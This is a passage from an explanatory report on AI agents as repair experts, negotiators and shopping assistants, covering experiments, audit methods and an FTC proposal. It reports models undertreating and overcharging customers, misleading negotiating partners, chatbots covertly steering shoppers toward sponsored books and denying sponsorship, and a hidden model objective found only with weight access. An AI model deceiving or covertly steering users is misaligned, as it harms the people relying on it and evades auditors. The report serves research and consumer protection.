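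Without rules, an expert profits most by giving everybody the minor treatment and billing for the major one. Customers who expect this look only at the price of the major treatment, p. They pay p for an even chance of $10, so they expect to gain 5 − p, which beats staying home if p is $3 or less. Competition pushes the price down to $3, because at $2 an expert would earn nothing. Customers then gain $2 on average and experts earn $1 per visit, but no serious problem gets solved. Unlike in Akerlof's used-car market, trade continues, because the price falls far enough to make up for the fraud.

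Now suppose that customers can verify which treatment they received, so experts can bill only for that one. Customers can predict which treatment an expert will give by comparing the markups (price minus cost). At prices of $4 and $7, the minor treatment earns the expert $2 and the major one $1, so the expert will always give the minor one. At $3 and $7, each treatment earns $1, so the expert gains nothing by cheating. The standard theory assumes that experts are honest in that case. Customers then pay $5 on average and always have their problem solved.

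Under a liability rule, experts must solve the problem but may bill for either treatment. They always bill for the major one, and competition pushes its price down to $5. At that price, an expert loses $1 on each serious problem and makes $3 on each minor one. Customers gain $5, the same as when they can verify the treatment, although those with minor problems pay for a major treatment they didn't get.

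| Rule | Predicted prices | Predicted fraud | Customer's average gain | Expert's average profit per visit | Market total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $3 for the major treatment | Undertreatment, overcharging | $2 | $1 | $12 |
| Verifiable treatment | $3 and $7 | None | $5 | $1 | $24 |
| Liability | $5 for the major treatment | Overcharging | $5 | $1 | $24 |

### GPT-5.1 as expert and customer

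Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1 play all eight roles, in 50 single-round markets for each combination of rule and objective. The prompt gave some experts no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the two sides' total payoff. Experts decided how they would treat each customer before knowing who would come, so the data show whether they intended to cheat, even if nobody came.

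Without rules, most of these markets collapsed. Experts with no stated objective charged about $5 and $8, those maximising their own payoff charged about $5 and $7, and no customers came. The customers were right to stay away, because all of these experts intended to give the minor treatment and bill for the major one. Only experts told to maximise the total payoff attracted customers. These experts treated customers honestly but charged so little that they lost money.

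In the markets with verifiable treatment, experts with no stated objective charged about $4 and $7, which rewards undertreatment, and every customer came. Experts maximising their own payoff charged about $5 and $9, which gives equal markups of $3, and nobody came. A customer who compared markups would have done the opposite. The GPT-5.1 customers seem to have looked only at how high the prices were, which made them easy to exploit. A customer who pays $4 for certain undertreatment gains $5 − $4 = $1 on average, less than the $1.60 for staying home. The customers who avoided the $5 and $9 experts were lucky, since many of those experts also intended to cheat.

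Under liability, every customer visited an expert, whatever the experts' objective, because no expert could leave a problem unsolved, but prices stayed above the predicted level. Experts with no objective or a selfish one charged about $8, so they kept $4 of the $6 that each visit created.

Erlei and Meub then had groups trade for 16 rounds without the liability rule. Prices fell and most customers soon started visiting experts, but the fraud continued. In the markets without rules, selfish experts undertreated almost everyone with a serious problem. Even when customers could recognise individual experts from one round to the next, they went back to those who had cheated them. The four customers in these markets earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds, but could have earned $102 by not visiting the experts at all.

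Customers of the selfish experts earned more, $160, when they couldn't recognise them, but this may be luck rather than an effect of reputation. They paid about $4 per visit and nearly always got the minor treatment, so they should have gained about $1 a round if half of their problems were minor. They averaged $2.50, which suggests that far more than half were minor. With no stated objective, experts undertreated 87% of serious cases when customers could recognise them and nearly all when they couldn't. Customers earned more when they could recognise these experts, $184 compared with $103, though some of that difference may also be luck.

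People cheat in this market too, but less consistently. In a 2011 experiment with nearly the same design, human experts undertreated 73% of serious cases when there were no rules. The rate fell to 53% when customers could verify the treatment, and to 36% when they could also recognise the expert. GPT-5.1 with no stated objective undertreated nearly every serious case when treatment was verifiable, whether or not customers could recognise it.

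Giving the experts a one-sentence objective changed their behaviour much more than these rules did. Experts told to care about fairness undertreated fewer than 5% of serious cases, and those told to maximise the total payoff undertreated between 3% and 13%. Experts told to care about fairness sometimes gave unnecessary treatment. An expert who charges $8 and gives the minor treatment earns $6, while the customer gains $2. If the expert gives the major treatment instead, both gain $2, but only because the expert has spent another $4 on treatment the customer doesn't need. Experts told to maximise the total payoff lost money over the 16 rounds when there were no rules, so few businesses would choose that instruction.

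GPT-5.1 might treat a car owner better than it treated these customers, because the prompt called the two sides Player A and Player B and told the model to stay in character and find a strategy for the game. But a business that wanted more profit could easily write a prompt much like the selfish one.

### Human experts who delegate to a model

The earlier study *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the same market with real people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When both sides were people and there were no rules, 66% of customers chose an expert, and experts overcharged in only 15–20% of their decisions. When Claude was the expert, with instructions to maximise the payoff of the person it represented, only 44–50% of customers chose an expert. Claude always undertreated and overcharged them, although it had been told in its prompt that its choices affected real people's earnings.

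One variation shows how a model's prices can make it look honest when it isn't. Erlei gave Claude 300 records of how human customers had responded to human experts' prices. In the market with verifiable treatment, Claude then charged $4 and $8 instead of $4 and $7, which made the markups equal. Customers came to Claude about as often as to human experts (67% compared with 66%). Claude gave all of them the minor treatment, so their expected gain was $1, less than they would have made by staying out of the market. Equal markups only remove the reason to cheat, and the theory assumes that experts will then be honest.

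Erlei also let human experts delegate their pricing and treatment to Claude. Most did, especially when they could choose Claude's objective. A small majority of those who chose an objective picked one that took the customer's payoff into account. Some customers saw which objective each expert had chosen, while others saw only the prices and whether the expert had delegated.

Without rules, the selfish version of Claude charged $3 and $5, while the version that maximised the total payoff charged $4 and $8. Despite its lower prices, the selfish version's customers gained nothing on average, because it always billed $5 for a 50% chance of $10. The other version treated people honestly, so its customers paid $6 on average and gained $4. When the objectives were hidden, 53% of customers who chose an expert went to a selfish model and 20% to one that maximised the total. Publishing the objectives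 changed those shares to 11% and 58%.

When objectives were published, 80% of customers came instead of 66%, and the market created 74% of its maximum value instead of 52%. In a separate condition where Claude was always selfish, telling customers so reduced the share who came from 70% to 56%. Disclosure therefore helped people avoid bad deals as well as find good ones.

Disclosure works only if the published objective is the real one. Erlei's experiment guaranteed this, but a company could publish a kind objective and use a selfish one. It would have a reason to do so, because without rules, experts in the experiment earned most when Claude had a selfish objective and customers didn't know it. Liability avoids the problem because customers don't need to know the expert's motives. With liability in place, publishing the objectives made no significant difference to how much value the market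 created.

### Bargainers that mislead and still get the worse deal

A customer in the repair market can only accept an expert's prices or walk away. Theory predicts that when two sides haggle, the better-informed one will usually take most of the gains.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Two copies of the same model bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and made an offer. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the price midway between the two.

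Suppose a seller could get $1.60 for a bag of rice elsewhere, and a buyer could buy one elsewhere for $2.60. Any price in between benefits both, so they have $1 of gain to divide. In one version, the seller knew both limits, while the buyer knew only that the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10.

The informed side did worse with every model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the informed seller, it got 29% of the gains and the uninformed buyer got 70%, equivalent to a price of about $1.90 for the rice. When both sides knew both limits, the split was nearly even. When only the buyer was informed, sellers got 62–68% of the gains, depending on the model.

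The informed agents did badly even though they misled the other side. GPT-5.2 rated each informed agent's honesty about its own limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. A second judge ranked the experiments in almost the same order but was more likely to call a statement a lie.

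The offers largely explain the result. In about two thirds of trials, the uninformed side opened with an offer that the other side couldn't profitably accept, such as a bid of $1.30 for the rice. It then made concessions, but from a favourable starting point. The informed side opened more modestly and conceded more than it did when both sides were informed, perhaps because knowing that a deal was possible made it too willing to settle. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed side still came out ahead, though uninformed buyers lost about half their advantage.

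This may not hold in other settings, since each model bargained only with itself, and the small model used for the training experiments didn't show the effect. In Huang and colleagues' much smaller experiment, the supplier did best when it knew the purchaser's limit.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's result rose from 0.65 to 0.72, where 1 is the best possible outcome, and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's drop is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

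The models' written reasoning shows that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Sellers then tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for much in return. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Making agents plan an explicit exchange before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient.

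So a model can have private information, understand it and mislead the other side about it, and still gain nothing. An auditor who read only transcripts would probably overestimate the harm.

### Training a model on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that depended only on the model's share of the gains and did not encourage deception.

Training the buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gains when it was the informed side, and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training the seller moved the price by 35–47% and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. With one training method, the seller's average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers typically paid more than the goods would have cost them elsewhere. The price shifts and the drops in honesty persisted with more expensive goods that the model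 hadn't been trained on.

Lower honesty doesn't fully explain the higher profits. The trained buyer's advantage nearly disappeared when the agents couldn't send messages, so it depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller still got better prices without messages but closed far fewer deals, so it relied on aggressive offers. A test that checks only the wording of messages could miss this kind of seller. When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, the result favoured sellers, and the agents failed to reach some deals that would have benefited both sides.

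Liu and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a model to sell to several buyers at once through negotiation. It learned to open with high prices and to probe for the buyers with the most money, and it earned substantially more than leading models without this training. Ordinary models' weak bargaining gives buyers little protection, because a company with sales data could train a model to bargain better.

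### Losing to a stronger agent

People can also lose money because the other side has a better model. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had older models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, weaker models paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer. Weak sellers lost more, earning 7–14% less than a strong seller would have.

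Many of the buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, although their instructions told them not to unless necessary. Suppose an agent has $36,000 to spend on a car with a list price of $30,000. If it reveals that budget, the seller may ask for $33,000. Some agents agreed to prices above the list price in this way. They had the list price all along, so they overpaid because of poor judgment.

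Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents in trades of real belongings. Claude models bought and sold items for 69 employees in four parallel markets, and the employees exchanged the goods sold in one of them. Sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more for the same item than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were sizeable relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another market. The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Anthropic doesn't report that Opus deceived anyone, and it may just have haggled better.

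### When tests of conduct and loss disagree

A conduct test asks whether the informed side misled the other side or cheated. A loss test asks whether the other side did worse because of something it didn't know. The two tests disagree about several of these cases:

| Case | Conduct test | Loss test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained models with private information | Fail, their messages were misleading | Pass, the uninformed side got the better deal |
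| Qwen3-8B trained as a seller | Fail, more misleading than before | Fail in the worst case, where buyers paid more than their limit |
| Claude with equal markups and hidden undertreatment | Fail, it withheld the treatment people needed | Fail, customers would have done better at home |
| Predicted overcharging under liability | Fail, the bill is false | Pass, customers expect it and the price allows for it |
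| Opus bargaining against Haiku | Pass, on the evidence reported | Pass, because the loss came from weaker bargaining and not from a missing fact |

The informed Claude Sonnet seller would not count as exploiting the buyer under the definition developed earlier, because its loss test requires the buyer to be worse off for not knowing. With $1 to divide, the buyer kept about 70 cents without knowing the seller's limit and 52 cents when both sides knew both limits. The buyer therefore gained about 18 cents by not knowing, and the seller would have earned 19 cents more if both sides had been fully informed.

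That verdict is right about the deal, but it is weak evidence of whether the model is safe to deploy. Training improved Qwen3-8B's bargaining without making it more honest, and a misleading model that bargains badly today could do harm after similar training. Developers should therefore report misleading conduct even when nobody has lost anything. Loss is the better measure for compensating users, because a buyer who kept 70 cents out of a dollar has nothing to recover.

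Project Deal shows why a loss test has to cover missing facts. The bike's owner got $27 less through Haiku, which a test based only on prices would count as a loss. If the owner didn't know that the service had assigned a weaker model, knowing it might well have changed their choice. But then it would be the service that exploited them, and only if it also gained from their ignorance.

### Is bluffing about one's limit deception?

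The honesty scores in *Used Car Salesbots?* rate what agents said about the most they would pay or the least they would accept. American law largely tolerates lies about these limits. According to *The Law of Bargaining* (Korobkin, Moffitt and Welsh, 2004), false statements about them are not grounds for a fraud claim, because they are common and no reasonable negotiator would rely on them. The paper describes an insurance adjuster who said that $900 was all he could pay to settle a claim, which wasn't fraud even if it was false.

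Lawyers' ethics rules are similar, though ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* reports that the bar association's ethics committee has warned of limits to this freedom. Courts have sometimes allowed lawsuits over invented third-party offers because the listener can't easily check whether such offers exist.

So a model can score low on honesty without doing anything a human negotiator couldn't lawfully do. But some of the models' statements went further. In one negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller twice misrepresented its costs. The price a seller paid for its stock is a fact, and a buyer might reasonably rely on a specific figure. A tester should therefore score claims about limits separately from claims about costs, outside offers and the product itself.

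The excuse for bluffing also depends on the listener expecting it. If a shop's sales agent says it can't go below $119 for a drill when it would accept $100, an experienced haggler will probably push for less, but a shopper who is used to fixed prices may believe it. The same lie is much more serious if the shopper's own assistant gives $119 as the shop's lowest price, because the shopper has good reason to rely on that. An expert's diagnosis is even less like a bluff. Korobkin and colleagues note that the case for liability is stronger when speakers present themselves as particularly knowledgeable, as a mechanic does when telling a customer that the gearbox has failed.

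The informed-choice benchmark needs a matching exception. In an ordinary negotiation between opposing sides, a tester should leave each side's limit, such as the lowest price the seller would accept, out of the facts that the buyer should have known. Otherwise, nearly every successful negotiation would count as exploitation, because any buyer who knew the seller's lowest price would have held out for it. The exception shouldn't cover an agent that the buyer reasonably believes is working for them.

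## Checking whether users and auditors can detect the steering

Someone who believes an assistant is working for them has little reason to check its advice unless something seems wrong. To find out how often shoppers notice steering, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) tested chatbots on 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks.

### Choosing an eBook with a chatbot

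Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it after the study. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, and a participant who wasn't steered would pick one about 20% of the time.

Across two experiments, whose predictions the researchers had registered in advance, participants shopped in one of five ways:

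- Search: an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, without labels.
- Neutral chatbot: a chatbot also showed sponsored books first, but described every book neutrally.
- Persuading chatbot: the chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books strongly and never to reveal this.
- Labelled chatbot: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
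- Covert chatbot: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b), and the results did not differ significantly between models.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
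| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Covert chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Participants who said they had noticed bias then named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, averaged across all participants, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

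Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made little difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade people changed the choices of about 344 in every 1,000.

The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but they seem to have persuaded people mainly by underselling the others. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them without enthusiasm. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the link may not be causal. Clearly false claims about sponsored books were rare, and shoppers can hardly be expected to notice that a chatbot has undersold a book they don't know.

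### Avoiding what one doesn't notice

One part of the US unfairness test is whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm. Under the five-condition definition, that depends partly on how likely users think they are to find something better by checking, and users who haven't noticed the steering will think it unlikely.

Only 22.3% of people noticed bias in the persuading chatbot, and probably fewer detected the persuasion. About 11% reported bias on the search page and in the neutral chatbot, where the descriptions weren't slanted, and those people often named the wrong books. Persuasion therefore made only about one more person in nine suspicious. The covert chatbot raised the share who noticed bias by just 4 points over the neutral one, which could be chance, but it raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 14 points.

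People who noticed the persuasion could usually tell which books it was promoting. Of the books named by those who reported bias in the persuading chatbot, 80% were sponsored.

The experiment can't show how many shoppers would have protected themselves in a real shop, because the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Reading a few reviews takes a minute or two, and asking for a neutral comparison table worked well in the flight tests. But people have to think of doing these things, and most shoppers had no reason to.

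Asking the chatbot whether it has a sponsor, the obvious check, may not work. The persuading and covert chatbots had instructions never to disclose sponsorship. In an earlier study of chatbot advertising, one participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

When nobody tells shoppers about the persuasion, it seems most of them can't reasonably avoid it. The deployer has a better defence if it labels the sponsored books.

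### What labels change

The share of participants choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 55.5% when labels and a warning were added. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a 15-percentage-point drop to a 4-point rise, so they don't rule out a useful reduction. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment.

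When sponsored books were labeled, 39.9% of participants reported noticing bias, but more probably saw the labels. The survey asked "Did you notice any bias" in the recommendations, and someone who had read every label might say no because they didn't consider an openly sponsored book biased.

The earlier study, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), tested the label itself. The researchers built a chatbot that worked product placements into its replies and tried it on 179 people, who were told only that the study was about the chatbot's personality. For 58 of them, each reply with an advertisement carried a small "Sponsored" link, modelled on search engine labels. About half of the 58 didn't notice the link, and hardly any clicked on it. In the slides for the published version, *Ads That Talk Back*, the researchers conclude that such labels are not enough on their own.

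When the advertisements were unlabeled, people rated the GPT-4o chatbot as more helpful and credible than the same chatbot without advertisements. Some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned the course providers Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Participants became much more critical once the survey mentioned advertising, and some called it manipulative. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ratings are only suggestive. The chatbot also put an advertisement in every reply where one was remotely relevant, which is probably more than a real company would do.

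People can also read a warning, believe it and still be influenced. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. People trusted the chatbot less when a banner warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. But the warning left them about as convinced that they were in the right, and no more willing to make amends.

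In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a detailed notice reduced a chatbot's influence much more than a simple label did. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. Without a notice, the chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference, although 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. When people saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

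The result may not carry over from political opinions to purchases, and the effect might fade as people get used to such notices. But it suggests that shoppers who see a "Sponsored" label learn which book somebody paid to promote without learning that the chatbot may also be underselling the other four. A shopping notice worth testing on the same catalogue might read, "I have been told to make this book more attractive to you than the others."

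A deployer that displayed such a notice could fairly argue that shoppers had a chance to protect themselves. An ordinary label would support that argument less, because it gives people no reason to doubt what the chatbot says about the unsponsored books.

### Whether the shoppers lost anything

The unfairness test also requires substantial injury. After choosing, participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. People who had used the persuading chatbot and people who had used the search page were also about equally confident that their book suited them.

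Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction instead of pushing people into choices they didn't want. That may be right, but the $1 offer is a crude test. Suppose a sponsored book is worth $1.20 to somebody who would otherwise have chosen one worth $1.80. They would turn down the dollar for either book, so the test wouldn't detect the 60-cent loss.

Participants in the experiment also had little to lose. In a pilot, nearly everybody took the money when offered $2, so few people can have valued their book at more than that. Being steered to a less suitable book probably cost them less than $2. Participants paid nothing for the books, and because the sponsors were chosen at random, sponsored books didn't cost more on average.

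Real sponsors have no reason to choose which products to promote at random. If a chatbot had the same effect on people buying drills, 34 more shoppers in every 100 would choose the $119 model over the $89 one. Among 100,000 shoppers, the extra spending would total about $1 million. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because a visible price difference gives people a reason to resist.

### Debriefing as an informed choice

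The researchers then told participants the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and let them reconsider the $1 offer. Among people who had used the persuading chatbot, 26 gave up their book for the dollar and 5 switched the other way. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions.

This is close in spirit to the informed-choice benchmark, since it reveals a missing fact and records whether people change their minds. It's a rough measure of that benchmark for several reasons:

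- Participants could swap their book only for a dollar, not for another book. Someone who now wished they had picked a different title, but still valued theirs at more than $1, would keep it.
- They had already heard the sales pitch. Learning that a book was sponsored doesn't tell anyone what the chatbot should have said about the others.
- Learning about the deception may have annoyed people enough to reject a book they liked, which would exaggerate the loss.
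- Some people change their minds whenever they get a second chance. The share keeping their book also fell by 1.2 points after the search page and 3.2 points after the neutral chatbot.

Compared with the neutral chatbot, persuasion accounts for only about 2 points of the fall, which could easily be chance.

The labelled condition gives a better estimate in one respect, because those participants knew about the sponsorship before choosing and could pick any book. Persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points over the neutral chatbot, and 28.7 of those points, more than four fifths, remained when people had the labels and the warning. The definition of exploitation requires the company's gain to depend on the user's ignorance, and even a lenient test would require disclosure to remove at least half of the gain. If sponsorship is the only missing fact, the persuasion was effective but did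 not meet the definition of informational exploitation.

The answer changes if the missing facts include a fair description of the other books. People who used the neutral chatbot had such descriptions, and only 26.8% chose a sponsored book. By that comparison, the whole increase in sponsored choices depended on what the persuading chatbot left out or played down. A tester could settle this by showing people the sales pitch and then neutral descriptions of all five books before they choose. Even then, finding exploitation would require showing that people lost something, and the $1 offer doesn't show that.

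### Two shoppers and one transcript

An auditor reading the eBook conversations could at least have seen that some books got longer and warmer descriptions. In one example from Li's study of slanted questions, even a perfect reading of the conversation wouldn't reveal who had lost.

A shopper is choosing between headphones A, at $103, and headphones B, at $114. B's maker is the sponsor. The table shows each product's scores out of 10 and how much each of two possible shoppers cares about each feature. "Sound quality" stands for the feature the assistant never asks about.

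| Feature | Headphones A | Headphones B | First shopper's weight | Second shopper's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound quality | 9 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Comfort | 4 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both shoppers truthfully answer comfort, so a separate program with no information about the sponsor recommends B to both.

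Li measures how well a product suits a shopper by multiplying each score by its weight, adding up the results, dividing by 10, and subtracting 0.01 for every $4 of extra price. For the second shopper, B comes to 0.80 and A to 0.53, so recommending B was right. For the first shopper, A comes to 0.76 and B to 0.52, so recommending B was wrong. The two conversations are identical, and nothing in them is false.

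Asking about sound quality and comfort would have shown how the two shoppers differed. The transcript shows that the assistant didn't ask about these, so a careful auditor could tell that the question it did ask was one-sided. But the auditor couldn't tell whether a particular shopper had been badly served, because the shopper's real preferences never came up.

Li's 40 test cases covered chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. With only a mild commercial incentive, GPT-6 Sol still asked about both important features in 39 of them, so no recommendation changed. Only the explicit instruction to leave out the rival's main strength caused harm.

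The slanted questions made 12 of the 40 simulated shoppers worse off and none better off. The average loss was 0.055, which Li's formula equates to paying about $22 more. That dollar figure is hypothetical, because Li invented the shoppers' preferences and wrote a simple rule to answer for them. All the products also followed the same pattern, with each option strong on one feature and equal on a third. The experiment therefore shows how the method can work, but it doesn't show how much real people would lose or whether any shop uses it.

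It also shows that an automated audit will miss this kind of steering if it checks only whether the advice fits the conversation. A language model acting as judge checked 20 of the slanted cases and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, though five of those shoppers had lost more than 0.05. The judge failed all 20 when it checked whether the questions covered the important trade-off.

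Language models are also unreliable at predicting how people will react to an advertisement. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, collected 18,576 human judgments on where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's reply, then asked eight leading models the same questions. Even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. Auditors who need to know what users noticed should therefore ask the users rather than rely on a model's prediction.

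### The records an auditor needs

An auditor needs the exact instructions given to every model involved, with a record of when they changed. Li's mild and explicit instructions were both commercial, but only one changed the recommendations. A summary saying that the assistant "considers partner offers" would fit both, so an auditor could not use it to distinguish them. In the headphone example, the program that made the recommendation had no sponsorship instruction, so an auditor who examined only that program would have cleared the system.

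Sponsorship data come next. They show which products earned the deployer money, how much, and when. A question about comfort looks innocent unless the auditor knows that the comfortable headphones are the sponsored ones. The data also let the auditor calculate what the company gained.

The auditor also needs to see the options that the assistant rejected or never saw. If the assistant recommended a $1,350 flight, the auditor can't work out the traveller's loss without knowing that the search also returned a $600 fare. Logs of what the model received will omit that fare if the deployer removed it beforehand, so the record has to begin with the full search results.

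Reading a model's instructions won't reveal a preference it acquired in training. To find one, the auditor needs to know what the developer rewarded and, ideally, to have an earlier version of the model for comparison. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an exercise in which one team had a model's weights and training data, while another could only send it questions. Only the first team discovered the model's hidden objective.

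Goyal and colleagues also found that access to a model's internal activity helps detect lies. Such access would be less useful in the headphones case, because the assistant didn't lie.

None of these records shows how users responded. Measuring that takes a randomised comparison. Ordinary sales tests aren't enough because, as Liu points out, sales rise both when an assistant finds people better products and when it steers them toward worse ones. A deployer could remove the sponsorship instruction from a random sample of conversations and compare what people buy with and without it. Reliably detecting a rise in sponsored choices from 27% to 30% would take about 3,600 conversations in each group, which a large platform could collect very quickly.

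That comparison measures the company's gain. To measure users' losses, the deployer could ask a random sample of users a neutral follow-up question before they pay. In Li's experiment, asking a second, neutral question in the doubtful cases removed almost all of the loss. For the two headphone shoppers, asking whether sound quality or comfort matters more would show which one needed a different recommendation. The shopper's answer is also the only evidence that the company can't already have in its logs.

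Outsiders still have to trust that the records are genuine. Goyal and colleagues tested audits in which a developer answers some questions with the model's response to a different input, and found that access to the model's internal workings was decisive for catching these substitutions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a log of training, deployment and monitoring events that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The log would also have to record the sponsorship instructions, and it would show whether an entry had been changed but not whether it was complete.

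Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, since the records contain trade secrets and users' private conversations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors may sometimes be able to make up for limited access with more data or computing power. But auditors could not distinguish between the two headphone shoppers however many extra transcripts they had.

In practice, auditors may get much less than they need. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. On those terms, an auditor couldn't test a shopping assistant by asking it the same question with and without its sponsor.

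## Deciding whether a finding is a violation and who answers for it

Suppose an auditor gets the records and finds that a sponsorship instruction raised sales of the $119 drill by three percentage points. Someone still has to decide whether that breaks the law and who is responsible. In 2026 the FTC proposed an approach that could cover such cases, although its main concern was politics.

### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

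The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the deception test to companies that market AI systems. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on it and published it on 1 July.

The FTC starts from the companies' marketing, such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It argues that AI companies have told people, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow, so people reasonably expect a system to pursue the user's objectives. Reed Smith (2026) quotes the central passage, in which the FTC concludes that companies are likely to deceive users if they steer outputs toward "unexpected objectives" without adequate disclaimers. The FTC lists profit, shaping public opinion and complying with state law as possible motives, and says the motive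 makes no legal difference.

Accuracy is one of several things users expect. Zweifel-Keegan's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* quotes the FTC accepting that chatbot users may want a balance of brevity, clarity, relevance and accuracy, or may ask for something deliberately untrue.

Ordinary errors are not deceptive in themselves. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC separates deliberate steering from hallucinations, false outputs caused by the technology's limits. An assistant that invents a price for a drill has hallucinated, but the company behind it could still break the law by misrepresenting how often this happens.

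A company can also steer users lawfully if it discloses the steering well enough to change what they expect. The further a system departs from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). A clause in the terms of service is not enough, and a single notice may not be either if later marketing restores the old impression. In the drill case, a line about the commission beside each recommendation would probably satisfy the FTC, but a disclosure on a welcome screen six months earlier probably would not.

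### Why the proposal is about ideology

The proposal came from a December 2025 order in which President Trump told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado has since replaced that law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the FTC thinks the new version raises many of the same concerns.

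This explains why the FTC focuses on "undisclosed ideological objectives". Its main examples are a developer that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts, and a company that puts "equity" ahead of accuracy to avoid liability in Colorado. The FTC claims that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers would obviously conflict.

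The argument that state law conflicts with federal law is weak. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that a company could obey both laws by changing its outputs as Colorado required and telling users it had done so. It is hard to see what conflict remains, since the FTC says that disclosure cures the deception.

On 31 August the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC intends to enforce existing law.

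### Does the reasoning cover commissions?

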